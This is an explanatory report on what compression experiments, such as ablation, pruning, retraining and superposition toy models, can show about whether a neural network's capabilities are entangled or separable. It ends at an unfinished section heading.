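# Are a neural network's capabilities entangled? What compression experiments can and cannot show

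## Networks, components and two ways of compressing them

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, which training sets through repeated small corrections on examples. One trained network can usually do many things. A large language model, for example, learns to predict the next piece of a text, but it can also translate, add numbers, recall dates and write code. Nobody assigns these abilities to separate parts of the network, but they may still end up separate, so that an engineer could remove one and leave the others working. Or they may share so much of the network that any cut damages several at once, in which case researchers call them entangled. Much of the evidence comes from compression, which means making a trained network smaller, because what a network can still do after losing half its parts is a clue to how its abilities were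 distributed among them.

The answer matters because much research assumes that networks have separable parts. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe reverse engineering a network as breaking it into simpler parts, guessing what each part does, and testing the guesses. This only works if there is a useful way to divide the network. Developers who want to remove a dangerous ability have the same problem. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) recounts how Deeb and Roger made a model unlearn the business questions in a standard exam-style test, then restored the knowledge by training the model on unrelated subjects such as chemistry. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tries to avoid this problem by reserving a set of weights for the unwanted subject during training, so that those weights can be erased afterwards. In *On the creation of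 narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) want small specialised models, partly because a coding assistant doesn't need to know Roman history and partly because a narrow system may have fewer dangerous abilities. They point out that if each skill had its own neurons, making such a model would be a trivial matter of keeping some neurons and removing the rest.

### A network small enough to check by hand

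A simple network might have two inputs, two neurons and two outputs. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and passes on the total, which is called its activation. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

The inputs are a and b. The first neuron has weights 1 and 1, so its activation is a + b. The second has weights 1 and −1, so its activation is a − b. The first output is half the first activation plus half the second, which equals a. The second output is half the first activation minus half the second, which equals b. For inputs 5 and 3, the activations are 8 and 2, and the outputs are 5 and 3. The network only returns its inputs, but it does two distinct things (reporting a and reporting b) with eight weights.

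Training uses a measure of error called the loss, which here could be the average squared difference between the outputs and the right answers over a set of examples. Each training step slightly changes every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and training repeats this step many times. The small network above has a loss of zero.

Practical networks stack their neurons in layers and add a nonlinear step at each neuron. A common one, the ReLU, replaces any negative total with zero. Without a nonlinear step, a stack of layers could compute only what a single layer can. The toy network leaves this step out.

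Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a running sum of the token's initial numbers and the output of every layer so far. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back in. Attention layers alternate with MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks. An attention layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel, each moving information from one token's stream to another's. An MLP block is a bank of ordinary neurons with a nonlinear step, and it processes each token separately. It typically has four times as many neurons as there are numbers in a token's stream.

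Because all these contributions are added together, removing one head just means leaving its term out of the sum. The effects are more complicated, since every later layer then receives a different stream from the one it received in training.

In this report, a component is any unit into which someone divides a network for study, and a decomposition is a way of dividing it. Even modest models can be divided in very different ways. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examines five language models of roughly two to four billion weights. These models have between 234 and 1,188 components when divided into attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 when divided into single MLP neurons.

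### Neurons or directions

The toy network's two activations can be plotted as the point (8, 2) on a plane, with one axis for each neuron. Increasing a moves the point along the diagonal (1, 1), and increasing b moves it along the other diagonal, (1, −1), so the same point is also 5 steps of (1, 1) plus 3 steps of (1, −1). Each neuron's activation depends on both inputs, but the number of steps along each diagonal depends on only one. In the usual vocabulary, the value of a is a feature, something the network represents. This feature is distributed over both neurons, although it has a direction to itself.

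The toy network's training doesn't favour either description. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees and making the compensating change in the output weights gives a network in which one neuron tracks a alone and the other tracks b alone, up to a constant factor. This network has the same outputs as the original, and therefore the same loss, because the loss depends only on outputs.

Elhage and colleagues make the same argument about a transformer's residual stream. Rotating every matrix that reads from it or writes to it leaves the model's behavior unchanged, so the stream has no privileged basis, meaning no set of axes that the design singles out. In an MLP, however, a ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the axes changes what the network computes. For this reason, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count the neurons of an MLP block as a privileged basis in *Understanding AI from the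 Inside*. According to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons, but often they do not. One reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using directions that overlap slightly.

Preferred axes do emerge in the residual stream, although the theory implies that it should have none. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) attributes them to Adam, a standard training algorithm whose updates depend on the choice of axes. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in 12 models. They matched each unit of one model to the unit of another that correlated with it most strongly, checked the correlation on fresh sentences, and repeated the process after rotating the axes at random. The average correlation was 0.27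 with the original axes and 0.25 with random ones. The gap had the same sign in all 12 pairs of models, so it is real, but it is small, and the best rotation they could find did much better than the original axes. The original axes are therefore not arbitrary, but these results give little reason to expect a cut between neurons to separate one ability from another.

If neurons are the wrong units, the most popular tool for finding better ones is the sparse autoencoder, a small two-layer network that learns to rebuild a larger network's activations from a very long list of candidate directions, using only a few for any one input. People can make sense of many of the directions it finds. Sharkey and colleagues list its weaknesses, two of which bear on compression. First, when researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with reconstructions from a list of 16 million directions, the loss rose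 to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. Second, the directions depend on the data used to find them, which casts doubt on the idea that they are the network's natural parts.

### What counts as a capability

Here, a capability means good performance on a stated set of inputs. Barez and colleagues report that researchers who look for the machinery behind a capability define it similarly, as "a dataset of queries that exercise it". The choice of inputs therefore determines what the capability includes and which components it needs.

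In the toy network, reporting a takes both neurons when the inputs are all pairs of numbers. If the inputs are only pairs where a and b are equal, the second neuron's activation, a − b, is always zero, so deleting that neuron changes nothing and the capability needs only the first. The number of neurons a capability needs can therefore depend on the test inputs, even when the weights stay the same.

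The same difficulty arises in language models, where capabilities have less clear boundaries. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) observes that a model may recognise the sentiment of a passage in one language and fail in another. Whether such a model "can recognise sentiment" depends on the test. Addition is even harder to separate from other capabilities. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that promotes answers ending in 5. It is active on plain sums such as 36 + 59, but also when the model works out the year of a citation or fills in a spreadsheet. Someone who defines addition by a list of plain sums and then removes that capability may also damage the model's handling of citations without testing for it.

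A single wrong answer does not show that a network lacks a capability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) requires a stable pattern of failures across groups of similar test items, because one failure may come from ambiguous wording or an error in extracting the answer.

### Removing parts and training what is left

Ablation means switching a component off to see what depends on it. The experimenter replaces its activation with zero (zero ablation), with its average over many inputs (mean ablation), or with its value on some other input (resample ablation). *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares these and other variants. If the toy network's inputs are 5 and 3, zeroing its second neuron makes both outputs 4, so the network can no longer report either input. Removing the direction (1, 1) instead makes the outputs 0 and 3, so the network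 can still report b but not a.

Pruning permanently ablates components, usually many at once. Michaud and colleagues give each component an ablation score, the absolute change in average loss on the chosen inputs when only that component is removed, and then delete components starting with the lowest scores. When testing every component would take too long, they estimate the scores from the gradient, which also guides training. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, distinguish sparse pruning, which sets individual weights to zero, from structured pruning, which removes whole layers, heads or channels (a channel is one position in a layer's list of numbers).

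A mask is a list of which components to keep and which to ablate. It can be derived from scores like those above or learned through optimization. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) keeps every weight fixed and gives each one an adjustable score. Training changes only the scores, and only the top-scoring few per cent of weights take part in the computation. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, learned masks over individual weights to find those responsible for a particular function. A circuit is a small set of components, together with the connections between them, that researchers believe carries out one task. The usual tests are whether removing the circuit ruins performance on the task and whether the circuit can still perform the task on its own.

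Other techniques change the weights. Fine-tuning trains an already trained network further, generally on a narrower set of examples. Further training meant to restore what a network lost to pruning is called recovery training. Distillation trains a smaller "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student can be a fresh network, or it can be a pruned network that undergoes recovery training with the unpruned original as its teacher. *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models* (2026) examines this second use alongside ordinary fine-tuning.

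Quantization stores each number in fewer bits, going from 16 or 32 down to 8, 4 or even 2. In *UniComp* (2026), a comparison of compression methods, quantized models kept more than 97% of the original's performance on tests of knowledge. This is evidence that weights have spare precision. But quantization leaves every component in place, so the result is almost no help in determining whether capabilities share components.

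### Frozen-weight and retrained compression

For the question of entanglement, the most important feature of a compression method is whether it allows the surviving weights to change. We fix a decomposition, a set of inputs and a tolerance, which is the amount of extra loss we will accept.

Frozen-weight compression removes components while every remaining weight keeps its trained value. A capability's frozen size is the smallest number of components that keeps the loss on the chosen inputs within the tolerance when all the others are ablated. Learning a mask by optimization still counts as frozen-weight compression, since the weights do not change. SparseGPT, a pruning method, is not strictly frozen-weight compression because it adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the removed ones.

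Retrained compression shrinks the network and then trains what remains, or trains a smaller network to imitate the original. A capability's retrained size is the number of components in the smallest network that reaches the same loss after training. It measures how small a network can be and still retain or learn the capability.

The two sizes can differ even in the toy network. The frozen size of reporting a is two neurons, because deleting either one makes the answer wrong. The retrained size is one neuron, because after the second neuron is deleted, training can change the first neuron's weights from 1 and 1 to 2 and 0, which makes the first output a again. The frozen size is already one if we count directions instead of neurons.

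With the same components, the retrained size can't be larger than the frozen size, because retraining can include no training. Experiments can only find upper limits on either size, because a model with 234 components has 2^234 possible subsets, far too many to try, and a training run may stop before the small network has learned all it could. So if an experiment fails to find a smaller network, one may still exist.

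Xu and colleagues trained a network of eight billion weights, which averaged 68.6% on eight question-answering tests, and then removed about half of it by deleting channels. With the remaining weights frozen, the average fell to 33.5%, roughly what guessing would give. Retraining on 50 billion tokens brought it back up to 66.3%. Before retraining, the score depended heavily on what they removed and how they chose it. It was 48.6% with another structured method and 64.3% when they deleted half of the individual weights.

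A good score after retraining is weak evidence that the pruned network still contained the ability. Xu and colleagues also trained a network of the same reduced shape from random weights. After training on the same 50 billion tokens, it reached 59.9%, about six points below the pruned network, so most of the climb from 33.5% was possible without inherited weights. With 250 billion tokens, as many as the pruned network had seen in its whole history, it reached 67.5%.

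## What it means for capabilities to be entangled

Researchers use "entangled" to describe at least four conditions, only one of which prevents an engineer from removing one capability while keeping another.

A capability can be spread over many components without being entangled with another. Translation and arithmetic, for example, could each use ten thousand neurons and have none in common. One component may also serve several capabilities, but this entangles them only if they can't work without it. A neuron that contributes a little to translation and arithmetic may not be necessary for either.

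Two capabilities may share a useful sub-computation. For example, the addition feature that promotes answers ending in 5 helps with both plain sums and working out the year of a citation. If citations also depend on another component that plain sums don't use, deleting that component removes citations and leaves addition intact. Superposition causes a different, accidental kind of sharing between unrelated features, and a change of axes may give each of them its own direction. But no change of axes will produce a second copy of a sum that two capabilities need and the network computes only once.

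The condition that blocks removal is that every choice of components that removes one capability also damages the other. Here, "entangled" means only this.

### A test for separability

The test needs a decomposition, a set of inputs for each of two capabilities A and B, and a tolerance e. Write L_A for the loss on A's inputs in the intact network, and L_A(S) for the loss after ablating a set of components S. Count a capability as ruined when its loss is as high as that of a network that ignores its input and always gives the same answer. Then A and B are separable at tolerance e if both of these hold:

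- some set S ruins B, and L_A(S) − L_A is at most e;
- some set T ruins A, and L_B(T) − L_B is at most e.

A and B are entangled at that tolerance if neither set exists, and separable in one direction if only one does. The tolerance must be well below the loss that counts as ruining a capability, or a cut that ruins both would count as separating them.

The two-neuron network from the previous section is small enough that we can test every set of neurons. Its neurons compute h1 = a + b and h2 = a − b, and its outputs are (h1 + h2)/2 = a and (h1 − h2)/2 = b. Suppose a and b are each +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability. Always answering 0 gives an average squared error of 1, so we count a capability as ruined if its loss is 1.

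Deleting h2 turns the first output into (a + b)/2. This is correct when a and b are equal and wrong by 1 when they differ, so the loss on a rises to 1/2. The loss on b also rises to 1/2. The other cuts have the following effects, where u is the direction (h1 + h2)/2 and v is (h1 − h2)/2.

| Removed | Loss on a | Loss on b |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 |
| h2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| h1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| h1 and h2 | 1 | 1 |
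| v | 0 | 1 |
| u | 1 | 0 |

When the components are neurons, the two losses are equal whatever the experimenter removes. The only removal that destroys b also destroys a, so the capabilities are entangled at every tolerance below 1. Rotating the coordinates changes none of the weights, but the components are now u, which equals a, and v, which equals b. Removing v destroys b without affecting a, and removing u destroys a without affecting b, so the capabilities are separable at a tolerance of zero.

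Now suppose b is always 0. Both neurons then hold a, and deleting h2 leaves an output of a/2. Training can repair this by raising only the output weight on h1, from 1/2 to 1. The network's capabilities are therefore entangled when the components are neurons and the weights are frozen, but h2 is dispensable when b stays at 0 and one weight can change. When the components are directions, a and b can be separated without any training.

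The repair works only for the narrow task. If b starts to vary again, the repaired output is a + b, and the loss on a is 1, twice what it was before the repair. Training that one weight could not have improved performance on the full task. When b varies, an output weight of w gives a loss of (1 − w)² + w², which is lowest at w = 1/2, the weight's value before the repair. Recovering a on the full task requires changing the weights that lead into h1 as well. The claim that "retraining restored the capability" is therefore incomplete unless the experimenters state which inputs they tested and which weights they allowed to change.

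The test can also be too easy to pass. If single weights count as components, zeroing the two weights that lead into the second output ruins b and leaves a unchanged. But this only stops the network from outputting b. The neurons still carry it, and anyone could recover it by attaching a new output.

### When one skill contains another

Suppose a network computes 23 × 4 by working out 20 × 4 = 80 and 3 × 4 = 12, then adding the results. Removing the adder ruins both addition and multiplication, but removing whatever computes the partial products (80 and 12) ruins only multiplication. The two skills are therefore separable in only one direction. It would be odd to call this a flaw, because reusing one adder is good design. A fairer test of entanglement would compare addition with only the part of multiplication that computes the partial products.

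The result also depends on how the network computes its answers and on what the test includes. A network may have memorised single-digit products such as 7 × 8, in which case it doesn't use the adder for them. It may also contain two adders, one for plain sums and another for multiplication. Addition and multiplication would then be separable in both directions, but only because of this duplication, so passing the test isn't always a sign that a network is well organised.

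One-way results have a second explanation. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, give the example of a person with a damaged knee who walks normally but can't run properly. Walking also uses the knee but demands less of it. Similarly, a cut that ruins multiplication and spares addition may have removed the partial products, or it may have weakened something both skills use, with the harder skill failing first. Testing the damaged network on long, difficult additions would help distinguish these explanations.

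In some cases, the way two capabilities are measured makes it impossible to lose the first and keep the second. Saldaña Ulloa (2026) asked in *Reading Without a Reader* whether comprehension and production are separable in language models. The comprehension score recorded whether a model gave the right word a higher probability than a particular wrong one, and the production score recorded whether the right word was the most probable of all. The most probable word must be more probable than the wrong one, so no damage to a network could ruin comprehension and spare production by these measures. Both scores also contained the probability of the right word, which accounted for most of the variation in each, so they would tend to rise and fall together whatever was happening inside the model. Saldaña Ulloa withdrew the measure. Multiplication and addition don't have this problem, because a network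 could in principle multiply without being able to add.

### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have long applied a version of the two-way test to people with brain damage. When one patient can do task 1 but not task 2, and another can do the reverse, they call it a double dissociation. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), describes a patient, KT, who read all regular and invented words correctly but only 47% of irregular words. Another patient, WB, read 90% of real words but couldn't read even the simplest invented ones. Neuropsychologists have traditionally inferred from such pairs that the brain has a separate module for each task. A double dissociation is better evidence for separate modules than the knee example, because a difference in difficulty can't by itself explain why each task sometimes fails alone.

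In 1995 David Plaut used an artificial network to show that the inference can fail. The network read 40 written words by converting letters into meanings and meanings into sounds. It represented each meaning as a pattern over 98 semantic features, and concrete words had more features than abstract ones. A loop of "clean-up" units pulled an approximate meaning towards the nearest one the network had learned. Every word used both the connections leading from the letters and those leading to the clean-up units, but damage to the first set mostly harmed abstract words, while damage to the second mostly harmed concrete ones.

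The explanation is that concrete and abstract words differ in degree. Concrete words have many features that support one another, so the loop can restore them well even when the signal from the letters is poor. Abstract words have few features and gain little from the loop, so they depend on a good signal. *Commentary on Thomas* points out that standard neuropsychological reasoning would have led researchers to infer separate modules for abstract and concrete words, although this network had none.

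Bullinaria is less impressed, because the letter connections and the clean-up connections are different parts of the network and contribute differently. On this view, the disagreement is mainly about whether to call them modules. Malharin and colleagues tested a simpler network with letter units, meaning units and no layer in between, which left less room for a division of labour. They trained ten copies from different starting weights, made ten duplicates of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. When they damaged only the connections from letters to meanings, most of the 100 networks did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. Damage to one set of connections could therefore produce either deficit. Damage to the connections among the meaning units mainly harmed concrete words, which suggests that some division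 of labour had developed even in this simpler network.

Chance can account for some of these results. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* argues that if one damages enough single-mechanism networks, a few will look selectively impaired in each direction, and that these apparent double dissociations are just the two tails of a bell curve. Bullinaria adds that small networks are especially prone to this, because one neuron can matter so much that it acts as a module. In Bullinaria's simulations, the spurious double dissociations disappeared as the networks grew, but only once they had tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden neurons as the task required.

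The same problem is worse when the separability test is applied to a language model, because an optimizer can search far more cuts than any clinic has patients and will select those that do best partly by chance. A separating cut should therefore still work on fresh inputs and do clearly better than random cuts of the same size. A strict tolerance also helps. Many of the networks that Malharin and colleagues damaged got worse at both kinds of word, only more so at one than the other, and would fail the test at a small e. Even a cut that meets all these conditions shows only that the two capabilities are separable in the chosen decomposition, not that the network has a part devoted to each.

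The same caution applies to recent work that damages language models and compares the results with aphasia, the loss of language after brain injury. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) reports that damage to MLP blocks pushed models towards vague or formulaic text that drifted from the prompt, while damage to attention produced a different pattern of symptoms. This is good evidence that the two kinds of layer contribute differently, but Plaut's connections also contributed differently. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) claims to isolate discrete circuits for distinct language functions, such as grammatical fluency. It used a classifier trained on clinical data to choose what to damage, and the effects were limited by the range of examples in that data. A test on other material is needed to show that the circuits serve these functions in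 general, and not just as the classifier defines them.

### Clusters in the wiring and division of labour

"Modular" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. A network is structurally modular if its wiring forms clusters, with many connections inside each cluster and few between clusters. It is functionally modular if different parts do different jobs. Structure is much easier to measure than function, so it would be useful if we could reliably infer function from structure.

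In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) built a network with two halves of 100 neurons each, and gave each half its own image of a handwritten digit. The network had to return one of the two digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if not. Each half therefore needed only to signal to the other whether its digit was odd or even, and could otherwise specialise in its own image. Béna and Goodman varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the halves that existed. They measured structural modularity as Q = ½ × (1 − p)/(1 + p), which runs from 0, when every neuron connects to every other, to 0.5, when the halves are separate.

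They measured specialisation in three ways. They retrained a narrow output layer on each half to see which digit it could identify. They also learned a mask for each digit and counted how many of the surviving weights lay in each half. Finally, they checked how much a half's activations changed when only the other half's digit changed. All three measures rose with Q, but only at high values of Q. At Q = 0.35, where about 18% of the possible connections between the halves exist, there was little or no specialisation. Two of the measures started to rise only after Q passed 0.49, when fewer than 1% of the possible connections existed.

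This is one architecture on one easy task, so the thresholds shouldn't be taken as general. The later version, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found a similar pattern in several variations of the network. Specialisation appeared only when the inputs had meaningfully separable features, was more likely when resources were scarce, and changed over time as information passed between the halves. So clusters in a network's wiring, including any that pruning reveals, are weak evidence that its capabilities can be separated. A lack of clusters doesn't show that capabilities are entangled, either. The two-neuron network has no clusters, because every input connects to every neuron and every neuron to every output, yet a and b separate perfectly along u and v.

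### The fractured entangled representation hypothesis

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary training tends to produce duplicate machinery, like the two adders in the earlier example, and calls the result a fractured entangled representation. A representation is "fractured" when the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, such as one way of counting bricks and another of counting apples. It is "entangled" when behaviours that should be independent interfere with each other, so that changing the hair colour in a generated picture also changes the foliage behind it. This sense of "entangled" is looser than the one in the separability test, since interference under some changes doesn't rule out a different change that separates the behaviours cleanly. The paper's ideal is a unified factored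 representation, with one mechanism for each concept and no interference.

Their main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. A small network drew each picture by converting the position of every pixel into a colour, and the software randomly changed the networks behind the chosen pictures. These networks are unusually easy to inspect because the picture shows the output for every input, and each neuron's activations form a picture too.

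Kumar and colleagues took a network that had evolved to draw a skull and used gradient descent to train another with the same architecture to draw the same skull. The two skulls look identical, but left-right symmetry appears early in the evolved network and persists through its layers, while in the trained network it doesn't appear until the output. The experimenters then varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network this could open the mouth or make the skull wink, while in the trained network it produced meaningless distortions. A network evolved to draw an apple had a single weight that swung the stem from side to side, but in its trained counterpart the weights that changed the apple's size also changed the stem.

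The two-neuron network suggests that the trained copies might be just as orderly as the evolved networks, and that the experimenters were looking along the wrong axes. To test this, they plotted the skull copy's activations along their principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most). The activations looked slightly tidier, but still far less tidy than the evolved network's. They also varied the weights along random directions, which still distorted the copy's skull but preserved the evolved skull's symmetry.

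These checks are stronger evidence of fracture than of entanglement. Any mixture of symmetric patterns is itself symmetric, so if the features in a layer were all symmetric along one set of axes, they would be symmetric along every set. The lopsided patterns in the copy therefore can't result from the choice of axes alone. Independent control, however, does depend on the choice of axes. In the two-neuron network, a and b are perfectly separable along u and v, but a change in a random direction would almost always alter both. Random directions would miss a good set of axes in the skull network for the same reason, so some untested axes might still separate the mouth from the eyes.

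The evidence is also narrow, covering three pictures (a skull, a butterfly and an apple) and very small networks that each draw only one picture. The result does not depend on the unusual mixture of neurons in Picbreeder networks, since copies built only from ReLU neurons showed the same disorder. The cause may be the pursuit of a fixed target rather than gradient descent, because earlier work had found that networks evolved towards a fixed picture, without people choosing along the way, were also bloated.

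Kumar and colleagues offer only suggestive examples for language models. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong in all three when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. It may have had a single way of adding, or it may have seen enough examples to cover every case, and we can't tell which from its answers alone. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute by testing what a model can do.

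*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, showed that a training penalty can steer gradient descent towards tidier representations. The experimenters trained a second network alongside the first to compress its activations through a very narrow layer and rebuild them. They penalised the main network whenever its activations were hard to rebuild. Networks trained this way to draw the butterfly had more symmetric neurons, although the quality varied from run to run and the experimenters judged it by eye.

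The compression penalty also helped a small transformer learn division modulo 97 faster. On this task, networks often memorise the training examples long before they can solve new ones. With weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights, the typical run took 98,000 steps to solve new problems, and adding the best version of the compression penalty cut this to 8,000. Without weight decay, the compression penalty cut the time from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000, though two of the eight runs that used it never learned to solve new problems. Some of the benefit may come from forcing activations through any bottleneck, because in one setting a compressing network with fixed random weights cut the time from 98,000 steps to 33,000.

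These results weaken the case that gradient descent must produce disorder. They don't settle whether capabilities can be separated, because activations can be perfectly regular even when capabilities can't be cleanly divided between neurons. In the two-neuron network, for example, h1 is a sum and h2 is a difference, yet deleting either one damages both outputs.

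## The argument from distributed representations

The two-neuron network represents only two quantities, so it has room to give each one a direction of its own. A large network may not have that much room, because it may represent far more features than it has neurons. The usual argument that capabilities are hard to isolate starts from this possibility:

1. A network represents more features than it has neurons.
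2. So its features lie along overlapping directions, each spread over many neurons.
3. A capability draws on many such features.
4. Compression removes neurons, attention heads or weights.
5. So removing any part affects many capabilities.

These five points are not enough to support the stronger conclusion that no cut can remove one capability and leave another intact, because a cut can affect a capability slightly without ruining it.

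### Five features in two dimensions

Suppose two neurons have to represent five features, each either absent (0) or present (1). The network can give each feature its own direction in the plane of the two neurons' activations, pointing to one corner of a regular pentagon. Small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* learned this arrangement. When several features are present, the activations are the sum of their directions.

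To read a feature back, the next layer measures how far the activations extend along that feature's direction. If only feature 1 is present, the reading is 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the two features on the far side. The 0.31 is interference, since the neighbours are absent. A layer of ReLU neurons can remove it by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and replacing negative results with zero. Multiplying the results by 1.45 restores feature 1's reading to 1 and leaves the other four at 0.

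The scheme fails when certain features occur together. If features 1 and 3 are both present, their directions largely cancel. The readout is then 0 for both of them and 0.45 for feature 2, which lies between them and is absent.

How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more occur together on about one input in a thousand. The pentagon's average squared error, summed over the five features, is then about 0.0013. The network could instead give two features a neuron each and always make the same guess about the other three, but its error would then be about 0.03, more than twenty times as large. If each feature is present half the time, the pentagon's error rises to 1.5, while the error of the two-feature arrangement is only 0.75. Superposition therefore reduces error only when features are sparse,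 meaning absent from most inputs.

The pentagon also illustrates point 5. If feature 1 lies along the first neuron's axis, the other four features depend on both neurons. Deleting the second neuron then leaves feature 1 readable, erases features 2 and 5, and makes features 3 and 4 impossible to tell apart.

### Computing with overlapping features

The pentagon only stores features. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves that calculations on features can overlap too. If each calculation needed its own neuron, a network would have to divide its work among separate neurons even if it packed its features tightly.

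The main example has m yes-or-no features, of which only a few are present at once. The task is to compute the AND of every pair, which is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. With 1,000 features, there are 499,500 pairs. The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair. Each neuron adds its two features, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU.

The solution that uses fewer neurons connects each neuron to a random subset of the features. The neuron adds up the features that are present, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it outputs zero unless at least two features in its subset are present. To detect whether features 1 and 2 are both present, the next layer averages all the neurons whose subsets contain both. If both are present, each of those neurons outputs at least 1. If only features 1 and 5 are present, and just one of ten such neurons also contains 5, the average is 0.1, close enough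 to zero. Sparsity helps for the same reason as in the pentagon, because when few other features are present, few of these neurons are active unless features 1 and 2 are both present.

Hänni and colleagues count a feature as represented with error ε if some fixed weighted sum of the activations comes within ε of its value on every input. By this measure, the number of neurons the task needs grows only as a power of the logarithm of m. When the input features are themselves in superposition, the number grows faster, to roughly m^(2/3) according to the abstract and roughly √m according to a theorem in the text. Both are far below the number of pairs. A wide enough layer with random weights also represents every pair, so training wouldn't have to find a special set of weights.

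These results are about very large m. The proof sketch for the simplest case uses (log m)^8/ε² neurons, times an unstated constant. With natural logarithms, a constant of 1 and an error ε of 0.1, this is fewer than one neuron per pair only when m exceeds about 400,000. The proof may use more neurons than necessary, and how few the task needs is a separate question about lower bounds. The theorem shows that computation in superposition is possible, but experiments are needed to determine whether trained language models rely on it.

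The construction is still useful for testing point 5 because we can calculate the effect of a cut. Suppose each neuron's subset includes each feature with probability 0.1, so that about 1% of the neurons contain both feature 1 and feature 2. Deleting those neurons makes the AND of 1 and 2 read zero on every input. The AND of 1 and 3 loses only the neurons that also contained feature 2, about a tenth of its total, so its reading drops from 1 to 0.9. The AND of 3 and 4 loses about 1% of its neurons. We can therefore remove one AND by deleting whole neurons, without retraining and with only a modest weakening of the others, even though every AND in this network is distributed and every useful neuron contributes to many of them.

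The damage grows as more is removed. Deleting the neurons for 100 unrelated pairs would remove about 63% of the layer, and the readings for the remaining pairs would fall to about 0.37 or lower. Point 3 is therefore important, because superposition is no great obstacle to removing a capability that needs only a few features, but removing one that needs hundreds may mean deleting much of the network.

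### Composition and superposition

"Distributed" can describe two quite different ways of using neurons, which Olah (2023) calls composition and superposition in *Distributed Representations*. Olah explains them with Thorpe's 1989 examples, in which neurons that are either on or off represent coloured shapes.

Four colours and four shapes make sixteen coloured shapes. The least distributed code has sixteen neurons, one for each coloured shape. A compositional code has eight, one for each colour and one for each shape, and represents a green square by switching on the neurons for "green" and "square". A code with maximal superposition needs only four neurons, because four on-off neurons have sixteen patterns, one for each coloured shape. No neuron in this last code stands for green, and most colours and shapes cannot be identified from a weighted sum of the neurons either.

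Composition and superposition use the same space, so more of one leaves less room for the other. Eight on-off neurons have 256 possible patterns, which can represent either eight features that occur in any combination or 256 objects that never occur together. Sparse features allow a mixture of the two, as in the pentagon, because combinations that rarely occur leave patterns free for other uses.

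Only superposition prevents us from understanding the neurons one at a time. In the compositional code, eight short descriptions cover all sixteen objects. In the four-neuron code, knowing the pattern for a green circle doesn't help predict the pattern for a green square.

Factual recall in language models appears to be distributed in the compositional sense. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be interpretable, although earlier researchers took this kind of spreading as a reason to give up on neurons.

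Composition makes the network easier to understand, but it also makes some narrow capabilities harder to remove. In the compositional code, deleting neurons can't remove green squares without also removing green circles or red squares. In the sixteen-neuron code, deleting one neuron would remove only green squares.

Olah also mentions a trivial sense of "distributed", in which a representation is just a rotated version of one that nobody would call distributed. An example is the two-neuron network, where a change of axes separated a from b.

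### When the right directions are known

Features spread over many neurons can clearly still be separable if the representation is only rotated. This is less obvious in superposition, where there are too many features for each to have an axis at right angles to the rest.

In the pentagon, erasing everything along feature 1's direction also removes about 10% of each neighbouring feature's squared length and 65% of each opposite feature's. This method is crude because it changes the activations even when feature 1 is absent. A better edit takes the corrected reading, with the 0.31 subtracted and negatives set to zero, and removes only that amount of feature 1's direction. When features occur one at a time, this edit eliminates feature 1 and leaves the other four unchanged, even though all five share the same two neurons. Ablating one entry in a sparse autoencoder's list works similarly.

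Even the crude method does less harm in a larger space. If a residual stream has 4,096 dimensions and the features point in random directions, erasing one direction removes on average 1/4,096 of the squared length of any other feature. Erasing 400 removes about a tenth, so the damage again depends on how many features the unwanted capability needs.

Point 4 therefore applies to common compression methods, but not necessarily to others. Someone who knows which directions represent a feature can remove those directions instead of neurons, and researchers have also tried to divide the weights into learned pieces. Superposition makes the directions harder to find, and sparse autoencoders find them imperfectly, but a feature may still be easy to remove once it is found.

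### Were the famous neurons misread?

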